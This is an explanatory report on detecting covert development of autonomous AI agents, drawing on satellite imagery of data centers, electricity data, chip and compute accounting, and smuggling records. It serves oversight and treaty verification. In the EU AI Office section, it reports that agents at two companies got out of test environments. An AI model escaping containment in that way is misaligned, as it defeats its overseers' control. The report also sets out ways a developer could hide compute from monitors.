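# Detecting secret development of autonomous AI agents from outside signs

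## What a hidden agent program is and who might look for one

An organization runs a hidden agent program when it develops autonomous AI agents and conceals the work from a body to which it must declare it, or when it develops them despite a ban. An agent here means an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human direction. A tool, by contrast, does a bounded task on request and leaves a person to choose any further actions. Some writers on AI policy want developers to keep building tools while governments restrict general agents, which can work across many fields. Such a restriction would have little effect if nobody could tell when a developer broke it.

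Researchers have no detected secret agent program to study. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies build and sell agents openly. The evidence on detection therefore comes from proxies such as estimates of data centers that companies never tried to hide, from proposals for agreements that no government has signed, and from analogies with secret weapons programs. The analogies need particular care because a hall full of AI chips, unlike a missile silo, has many innocent uses.

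### The blurred line between tools and agents

Suppose a firm is licensed to sell a coding assistant. With this tool, a programmer selects a faulty function, asks for a fix, reads the suggestion and decides whether to keep it. The firm has a covert agent program if it also trains the model, without the regulator's knowledge, to run whole projects alone. Given a one-line brief, the model plans the work, writes the code, runs the tests, repairs what fails and ships the result, and no person approves the steps in between.

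In a hidden agent program, the developer conceals agentic training, which rewards a model for completing multi-step tasks with software. Developers mostly use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens behavior that scores well. The attempts take place in RL environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as a code repository or a copied website, that score each attempt automatically.

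Real systems are harder to classify. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the research and found no standard definition of "agent". Researchers apply the term to systems that merely call other software, systems that pursue a long objective independently, and systems that adapt their behavior over time. OpenAI's definition emphasizes doing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) cites a finding that no clear legal definition existed at the end of 2025 either. A legal article, *The Law of Stop* (2026), describes a scale from systems that propose an action for a person to approve, through systems that hand back control when they meet something unexpected, to systems that run continuously unless a person overrides them.

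A developer can also move a product along that scale without changing the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. The paper takes one example agent and one request, a question about the economic impact of generative AI, and varies the user's role across five levels while the model stays the same. A firm could turn its assistant into something close to an agent by deleting an approval step, and an outside observer would not see the change in satellite images or customs records.

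Agentic training is probably a better target for detection than autonomy itself. A model that loses track of a project after ten steps is of little use working unsupervised, and training it to keep track for longer takes tasks, chips and people, all of which someone outside the firm may notice.

### Why some would allow tools and restrict agents

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the best-developed case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre argues that the risks are gravest when an AI system is highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Developers train general systems rather than programming them step by step, so they cannot fully predict what those systems will do. When a passive system produces a surprising output, a person decides whether to act on it, but an autonomous system acts on it directly. Aguirre adds that competition pushes companies and armies to hand more and more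 decisions to AI, and that capable systems could design still more capable successors, until nobody can control the result.

Aguirre also argues that people would lose surprisingly little by not building autonomous agents. Biologists and chemists with powerful tools could make much of the progress that advocates expect from agents. Some cures would arrive later, which Aguirre considers a real loss, but a society that waits can still build agents once it knows how to make them safe.

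The proposed rules rely heavily on counting computation. Developers would report any model whose training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations per second, which Aguirre equates very roughly with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The rules would also set hard caps of 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm without proof of fault, and they would need licenses before developing the most capable systems.

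This is narrower than a ban on agents. Aguirre would put a lighter burden on a trustworthy but limited personal assistant, even one that is both general and autonomous. The essay lists advanced coding assistants among tools, next to "competent but narrow and controllable agents." So the firm's licensed product is clearly a tool, while its secret project falls in a gray area that depends on how broad and capable the system becomes. The computation caps don't resolve the project's status, because a firm could do a good deal of agentic training below them, and Aguirre admits that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk.

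*Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in the essay Keep The Future Human, comes closer to the distinction an inspector would need. It requires that people stay centrally involved and keep the key decisions. Wherever a system does act alone, its maker must guarantee limits on what it can do, state the probability that the guarantee fails, and justify that number. An inspector could ask for the number. Judging whether people really keep the decisions is harder, because a log of human approvals looks the same whether the person read each proposal or approved them all without reading.

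### What a program leaves behind

The coding firm's project would pass through roughly seven stages, some of them overlapping.

1. Staff. The firm hires engineers who know reinforcement learning or moves them from the assistant team. Job advertisements may show it, and so may a sudden silence from people who used to publish.
2. Chips. The firm buys or rents computing capacity. Shipments pass through customs, payments pass through banks, and large clusters draw power and give off heat. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose collecting all of these traces.
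3. Tasks. The firm buys RL environments or pays contractors to build them. Sellers keep invoices, and contractors know what they built.
4. Training. Long stretches of heavy chip use appear in electricity and cloud records. Inside the firm the work leaves code, logs and notes, because, as Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out, research is difficult and researchers benefit from writing things down.
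5. Testing. Engineers try the agent on sample projects, sometimes with a route to the internet. Other people's servers may then record its visits.
6. Internal use. The agent starts doing the firm's own work. Outsiders might notice software arriving faster than the known staff could write it, and perhaps nothing else.
7. Release. The firm puts what it has learned into a product. Customers and testers can then ask why a supposed coding assistant handles fifty-step jobs so well.

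A firm that wants the agent only for itself can use it internally and never release it. Any method that depends on examining products will then find nothing.

A signature is an observable trace that an activity tends to produce. It becomes an indicator when somebody collects it and treats it as evidence for or against a covert program. Suppose the coding firm buys several hundred simulated code repositories. The unread invoice is a signature, and it becomes an indicator when an auditor finds and reports it. If the firm bought the repositories to check its licensed assistant for bugs, the report is a false alarm, an indicator that points to a covert program where none exists. Ordinary business can produce every trace in the list, since AI companies hire, buy chips and improve their products all the time. A monitoring body that reacted to each trace would spend its time investigating honest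 firms, but it would miss the dishonest one if it ignored them all.

### Who might run one

Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Scher considers a ban on all research that advances the most capable AI, which is wider than a ban on agents, but the paper's three kinds of violator also fit a ban on agents well.

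Covert state projects have strong security and possibly secret data centers, and the people responsible for verification may not know the projects exist. Established companies (Scher's examples are OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect) are very good at AI development, generally obey the law and have known addresses. The third group is rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, some of whom may act from ideology. Scher expects this group to progress slowly or through a wholly new approach, if at all.

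The coding firm belongs in the company category. Anyone can find a company's building, so the difficulty is learning what happens inside it. With a state project, investigators must also find the building. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest part of the problem.

Small groups are a concern because research can need very little hardware. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced around half of them with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable. However, the figure covers only the invention of methods, not the training of a finished agent. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that wants to test its idea at a larger scale needs more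 chips, which makes it easier to detect.

A ban would also shrink the field. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. Automation, however, would make a covert program easier to hide. Once AI systems can do most AI research, the program needs fewer people, so fewer people can reveal it.

### Who could look, and with what powers

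The evidence an outsider can see depends largely on whose permission they need. Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods on that basis. National technical means, such as satellites and intercepted communications, work without the target's consent. Inspections need the consent of the suspected state, and methods built into chips need rules for hardware makers. Five kinds of collector could use some of these methods or gather other evidence.

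| Collector | What it could examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Images, intercepts, informants, power and trade data | They see buildings and purchases more easily than computations |
| Regulators | Documents, testimony, models | They need a law that covers the conduct and a company to address |
| Treaty inspectors | Sites, records, staff | No treaty on AI agents gives them entry |
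| Hired auditors | Code, logs, accounts | Unless a law sets the terms, the company does |
| Open-source researchers | Commercial satellite images, job advertisements, papers, products | They cannot compel anyone to answer |

Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that intelligence agencies have no reliable way to learn in detail what another state's chips are computing. Satellites and spies reveal the broad outline of an AI effort but little about its content. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today, even with cooperation, but could do so after about five years of serious work. Treaty inspectors have a strong model in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher notes that it allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, and that the state has no right to refuse. No member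 has ever requested such an inspection.

Among regulators, the European Commission has the broadest powers over models. According to the Commission, its AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to request information, require measures to reduce risk, fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, and restrict or recall a model. A provider must also tell the Commission if it knows that a model in development will rank among the most advanced. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate models, with access to source code if necessary, when written answers are not enough or when it suspects a risk on a European scale. The rules also cover models inside agents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office runs a confidential channel for insiders.

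The same Act has a gap that could cover a hidden program, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A current dispute is testing that exclusion. After agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments, the AI Office demanded information from both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office had found their voluntary answers insufficient, and that lawyers think the exclusion protects testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that formal proceedings could open in December or January, perhaps on the theory that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. If that theory fails, a firm might keep an agent in "research" indefinitely and use it every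 day. The office is also constrained by staffing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony when it suspects that a business has treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. Curi (2026) revealed in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which also describes a plan to make executives testify. An FTC investigator could find a hidden agent program this way, but would need a consumer harm to start from,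 and an agent used only inside the firm may not cause one.

Three states have laws aimed at developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside access by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so.

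None of these European or American laws bans agents. A company that hid its agentic training from all of these authorities today might breach a duty to notify, report or assess risk, but it quite possibly would not break any law.

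## Finding undeclared data centers from imagery, heat and power

Investigators who suspect a covert state project must first find its building, and the best physical clue is heat. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so a hall with tens of thousands of them needs large cooling machinery on its roof or beside its walls. A satellite can photograph that machinery and the equipment that brings in the power.

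Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, uses such evidence for a public survey of AI data centers. These sites are commercial and operate openly, so the methods would probably work less well on a covert program.

### From a news story to a number of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the search usually begins with a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or an entry in an existing database, and rarely with a satellite image. In one case, the researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

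After finding a candidate, an analyst has to rule out a warehouse or factory, which can have the same size and flat roof. A data center normally has cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the building and an electrical substation nearby. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Most of these features show up in images with 50-centimeter pixels, but counting the small fans on some cooling units takes pixels of 30 centimeters or smaller. Appearances also vary by country. For example, Chinese operators often put their substations indoors.

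In the United States, permits supply some of the missing information. Backup generators usually burn diesel and pollute the air, so the owner needs a permit. The application often gives the number and capacity of the generators, the address and the building plans. A secret program would presumably not publish any of this information.

The analyst then estimates cooling capacity from the cooling equipment. Epoch fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses a unit's type, floor area, and number and diameter of fans to predict how much heat it can remove. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

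Two more calculations lead from cooling to chips:

IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lights. The equipment overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking around each AI chip, and Epoch often sets it at 1.74. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so with that overhead, a site with 100 MW of IT power could hold roughly 80,000 of them.

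The true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, because operators can run the same unit at different settings. Epoch has seen smaller errors in practice, with predictions between 77% and 118% of the reference figures it had for comparison. Its researchers calculate that 80% of their IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. However, they tuned the model partly on those same reference sites, so it could do worse on an unfamiliar design. Misidentifying the equipment causes far larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers applied their cooling-tower model to what turned out to be air-cooled condensers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which they considered unrealistic for a building of that size.

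Estimates of a site's computing capacity also depend on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, assuming it uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. Assuming H100s instead would give about 140,000. In August 2026, Epoch AI judged one building at the site operational partly from colored smears over its cooling fans, which appear when the blades turn while the satellite takes the picture.

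### How much the survey finds

In December 2026 Epoch estimated that its survey covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The share in November 2025 was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

The 46% compares the sites Epoch has studied with an estimate of all the AI chips sold, so it is not a detection rate. Epoch gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so its researchers could probably find some of the missing capacity if they looked. Other sites are harder to find. A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside, and sites below 100 MW attract less press attention.

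The survey's dependence on leads is a bigger problem for anyone looking for a covert program. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite photography poorly suited to finding data centers without leads, because the buildings may look too generic. Commercial images also cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so covering an area the size of Iceland once would cost at least $1.5 million, and analysts would still have to examine the images.

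### How small a site can be

Software could do some of that examination. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 1.2, 0.5, 3.2 and 0.5 MW.

A sample this small supports only a rough conclusion. Missing four out of four small sites is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate as low as 47%. Detection was perfect above 10 MW, but a classifier that finds all of 20 large sites could still miss up to 14% of such sites in general. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

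False alarms matter as much as missed data centers. If a program scanned a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 buildings.

Smaller sites are likely to be harder to detect, for physical reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared three sizes of facility with the ordinary buildings and electricity customers around them.

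| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Visible cooling | Buildings with similar equipment | Similar electrical loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground | 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus cold stores and large hospitals |
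| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, plus millions of US businesses |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the largest of these sizes, is unusual because it fits into about 2,000 square meters but has an array of cooling towers, which a building that small rarely needs. The 3% in the table probably overstates how many buildings look similar, because it includes small rooftop units. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can instead use chillers, boxes that many commercial buildings have on the roof or beside a wall. At 100, the whole facility fits into a 12-meter container, and nothing on the outside distinguishes it.

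Electricity records can also point to a data center, because data centers draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility company would notice a steady 10 MW load, but it could also come from a smelter or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. The data center counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which probably missed many Chinese and corporate sites even then.

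This is a problem for rules based on computing capacity. A site at Aguirre's proposed cap, roughly 100,000 H100s, would be hard to hide, but one at the reporting threshold of about 1,000 has the same cooling equipment as a supermarket. By Aguirre's conversion, 1,000 H100s at full speed would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training that would also trigger a report. At 40% of full speed, a more realistic rate, they would take just under ten months. As chips improve, developers will be able to fit more computing into a site too small to recognize.

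### Hidden sites and visible construction

These estimates assume that the operator does not try to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if it did, investigators could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. For example, an operator could generate its own electricity, so no utility would have a record of it. Chip sales set a rough upper bound on hidden capacity, since on the order of a million chips have no traceable owner.

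A data center is often easier to spot during construction than in operation, because land clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof and cooling equipment are all visible as the work proceeds, while a finished site changes little from month to month. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts construction time at under two years for the largest sites. Analysts can also use images from those months to check the owner's claims. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared the announcement with an image from April 3 that showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion around August.

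The difference between construction and operation would be even greater for underwater data centers. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed. It would draw 150 to 200 MW and need perhaps 75 to 100 capsules, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Power and cooling would be manageable, since existing submarine cables carry larger loads and seawater would remove the heat.

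Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians on land fix many faults by hand, sometimes by unplugging a network connector and plugging it back in. Nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule, so the operator would need a lot of spare equipment and would still lose time. Teague and colleagues think that only a rich state that cared more about secrecy than cost would manage it.

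Once the cluster was running, outsiders would struggle to notice it. Teague and colleagues calculated how fast the water must move to carry the heat away:

current speed = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × temperature rise × cluster width × depth of mixing)

By one estimate, an underwater cluster 100 meters wide that gives off 200 MW of heat would warm the surface by 0.3°C in a current of about 0.17 meters per second, if the heat mixes through 10 meters of water. That is within natural variation, and coastal currents are usually much faster, which would reduce the warming further. A similar cluster in a lake or sheltered inlet would be easier to detect, because it could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C. Detecting a cluster by sound would also be difficult. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a floating sensor would have to come within about 5 to 20 kilometers to pick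 this up, which generally means entering the suspected state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also make the same hum.

Building such a cluster would be much more conspicuous. Shipyards would have to make dozens of pressure-resistant hulls, and only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills. Perhaps 20 to 30 of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships can lay the necessary power cables. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and satellite radar can find those that switch off their transmitters. However, a state that finished the work before anyone began watching would avoid this scrutiny, at least until repair ships visited the site.

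Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a less likely hiding place for a data center than a mine or an ordinary industrial building. On land, technicians can reach the machines, deliveries attract no attention, and the operator can pass off excavation as mining. A finished site on land may be easier to detect than one underwater, but its construction is easier to disguise.

### Who can get images and power data

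Almost anyone can get satellite images. Intelligence agencies have their own satellites, while researchers and journalists can buy sharp commercial images or download free ones with ten-meter pixels, which are good enough to show land clearing. Campaigners can learn to use these images from sources such as *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking*, a webinar the Center for Progressive Reform held in February 2026 with an environmental group in North Carolina.

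Thermal images could become similarly accessible. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, records heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. That might be enough to show whether the chillers on a particular roof are giving off heat, though the Federation of American Scientists still treats this as a subject for research.

Aircraft can get closer than satellites and photograph a building from the side, but they need access to the airspace. In spring 2025, an environmental group flew over Elon Musk's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and found 35 gas turbines, when the company had permits for 15. A foreign government could refuse such a flight.

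Electricity records are much less available, because the utility company holds them. A regulator may be able to demand them in its own country. Treaty inspectors would need the state's cooperation, and a foreign intelligence agency would have to get them secretly. Open-source researchers can use only what a utility chooses to publish. Memphis's utility happened to publish a lot, including a satellite image with the Colossus substations marked and the amount of power the site would receive.

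### One building, many kinds of computing

Even a correct estimate of the number of chips at a site does not show who is using them. Epoch AI's researchers often cannot tell which AI company rents a particular site, because the contracts are secret. Cooling equipment indicates how much computing a site could do, but Epoch estimates that average power consumption is only 60% to 80% of capacity. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. They recommend that governments track the chips rather than search for buildings.

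The coding firm's chips, for example, might be answering customers' requests, improving the licensed assistant or training the hidden agent, and the roof would look the same in each case. A power meter at the site could narrow the possibilities, but somebody would need access to install it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, separated training from the everyday running of models in simulated data. Agentic training is harder to distinguish because the model spends much of it attempting tasks, which requires the same kind of computation as serving a paying customer.

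## Checking chips, electricity and cloud contracts against declared work

Records of AI chips begin before anyone uses them. The manufacturer records how many it made, the seller records who bought them, the utility records how much electricity the building used, and the cloud company records who rented the machines. Reconciliation means comparing these records with the work a developer has declared, to find out whether any chips or hours are unaccounted for. It could help with a company such as the coding firm, whose computing outsiders can't see even though they can find its building.

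### Chips, hours and electricity

An inspector would first work out how many chips the firm has running:

chips installed = chips bought − chips in transit or storage − chips retired or resold

The next step is to work out how much of their time the firm has left unexplained:

unexplained remainder = chips installed × hours in the period − declared hours − idle and repair hours

Suppose the coding firm has 12,000 H100s and declares a year's work.

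| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Available (12,000 chips × 8,760 hours) | 105 |
| Answering customers' requests | 62 |
| Improving the licensed assistant | 20 |
| Idle time and repairs | 15 |
| Unexplained remainder | 8 |

The remainder equals about 900 chips running all year. At 40% of full speed, they would perform roughly 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the firm could fit a training run above Aguirre's reporting threshold into less than 8% of its capacity. But the gap doesn't show that it did, because engineers forget to log experiments, servers crash and lose their records, and chips sit idle for longer than managers think.

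The firm could also record secret work as declared work, leaving no chip-hours unaccounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes "compute accounting", in which inspectors check individual entries as well as the total. The data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, and inspectors re-run a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The paper says such trusted computers would be hard to achieve.

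Electricity use offers a partial check, because a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one. If a firm trained an agent on chips it claimed were idle, the meter reading would be too high for idle chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest using power meters and similar sensors to estimate a site's total work and compare it with the declared total. They list predicting how much power a given AI job should draw as an unsolved problem.

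For the coding firm, a 5% error in that prediction at full load would equal about five million chip-hours, most of the remainder. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a site's total draw, including cooling, at roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a hot summer could cause part of such an error. It would also be hard to expose a false label with a meter, because the chips are busy either way.

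### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have used similar arithmetic for decades. At a plant that processes plutonium or uranium, they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference is rarely zero, even at an honest plant, because material sticks in pipes and instruments are imperfect. Inspectors therefore ask whether it is larger than measurement error would explain. At a big plant, that error can be large enough to hide the material for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the rough amount from which someone could make a bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its error could reach 80 kilograms.

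Chips should be easier to count than plutonium, since each one is a separate object and can carry a serial number. Inspectors with a complete list could check every chip in a building against it. Chip-hours are harder to account for, because inspectors have to infer from logs and meters how each chip was used, much as they have to estimate the amount of plutonium in a pipe.

### How many chips outsiders can trace

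There is no public register of chip serial numbers, so outsiders have to estimate even how many chips exist. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten reported Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million to specific companies and attributed 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

A 1% counting error in that total would be about 202,000 H100-equivalents, or twenty times the size of a covert program with 10,000. In April 2026, Epoch AI announced a larger error. It had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its category for "Other" owners, where a covert program's chips would probably appear, and this had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

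Some imprecision is unavoidable with public data. Epoch AI infers Nvidia's sales from the company's revenue and the prices of its chips, then divides the revenue among chip models. In most of the resulting ranges, the high end is about twice the low end. The researchers can check the totals against supplies of memory and other components. The totals include chips that owners have since retired.

Delivery delays also make it harder to match chip sales to chips in use. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the chips can take months to reach a working data center. Epoch AI estimates that sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were in operation, assuming a one-quarter lag. Inspectors could therefore mistake a stolen shipment for a delayed one for several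 months.

Most of the "Other" owners are probably ordinary businesses. Epoch AI thinks the most important group is the "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips. There are at least dozens of them. The category also includes national AI projects, scientific laboratories and companies that buy their own machines for privacy. An investigator looking for a suspicious buyer would have to rule out thousands of legitimate purchases.

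The figure of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is also out of date, since it is for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU chips it makes for Google. If the total grew as fast as sales, it would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and a 1% error would be 500,000. A covert program doesn't have to grow that fast, so it becomes harder to detect within the total each year.

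Inspectors could track new chips much better if they started at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could record each chip there and follow it to a declared data center. They would still have to find the millions of chips companies bought before the agreement began.

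The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty that would combine factory monitoring with a search for existing chips. One of its researchers guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would still go unmonitored, but says nobody knows the real number. Even the low end would be enough for a 10,000-chip program. The number of unmonitored chips should fall as they wear out, though the researcher knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

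### Smuggling as a test of sales records

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have to get the chips past sellers, customs officers and investigators, so their success is a fair test of how well existing records track chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. Smuggling makes records of who has the chips wrong, but it doesn't affect the world total, since Nvidia still sold them to somebody.

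The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, they added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised this to about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000.

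The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's central assumption is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody has measured the share for AI chips.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's black-market calculation also uses the think tank's method, so the three estimates are not independent and could share the same mistakes.

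The largest prosecution concerns employees of the server maker Supermicro. The US Department of Justice accuses them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. The indictment explicitly claims that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. It also compares the buyer's orders with its capacity, alleging that the buyer could not store or use all the servers it was ordering. When Epoch published its estimate in April 2026, courts had not yet ruled on most of the allegations it counted.

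Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is an even clearer example of an unexplained remainder. Epoch cites reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia cataloged only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, may be in China, but could also be in storage or at a site missing from the catalog. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none were smuggled.

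Customs records have gaps too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but two countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. The research group C4ADS (2026) searched six months of government records for diverted chips and warned that its findings almost certainly understate the volume, because it could count only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents.

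On December 3, 2026, the US Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and the company's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Huang said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*).

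According to Epoch's figures, smugglers took between 1.4% and 8% of the world's chips. Sales records that are accurate for the other 92% or more would do little to help find 10,000 chips. A treaty with factory monitoring should do better than current export controls, which don't track each chip after its sale. Smuggled chips are also weak evidence of a secret program to develop AI agents, because many buyers probably want them for ordinary commercial work. One broker's customer, for example, was an electrical appliance company.

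### Agentic training in the accounts

Even an inspector who could account for every chip would have trouble telling agentic training from serving customers, because the model's attempts at training tasks use the same kind of computation. Only the updates that follow the attempts look like ordinary training.

Whether attempts or updates use more computing depends on whether the inspector counts arithmetic operations or chip-hours. A model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about 2N operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, and about 6N to learn from it. Updates can therefore take more operations. However, attempts tend to take more chip-hours, because chips usually work much less efficiently when they produce text one token at a time, and developers may discard many attempts.

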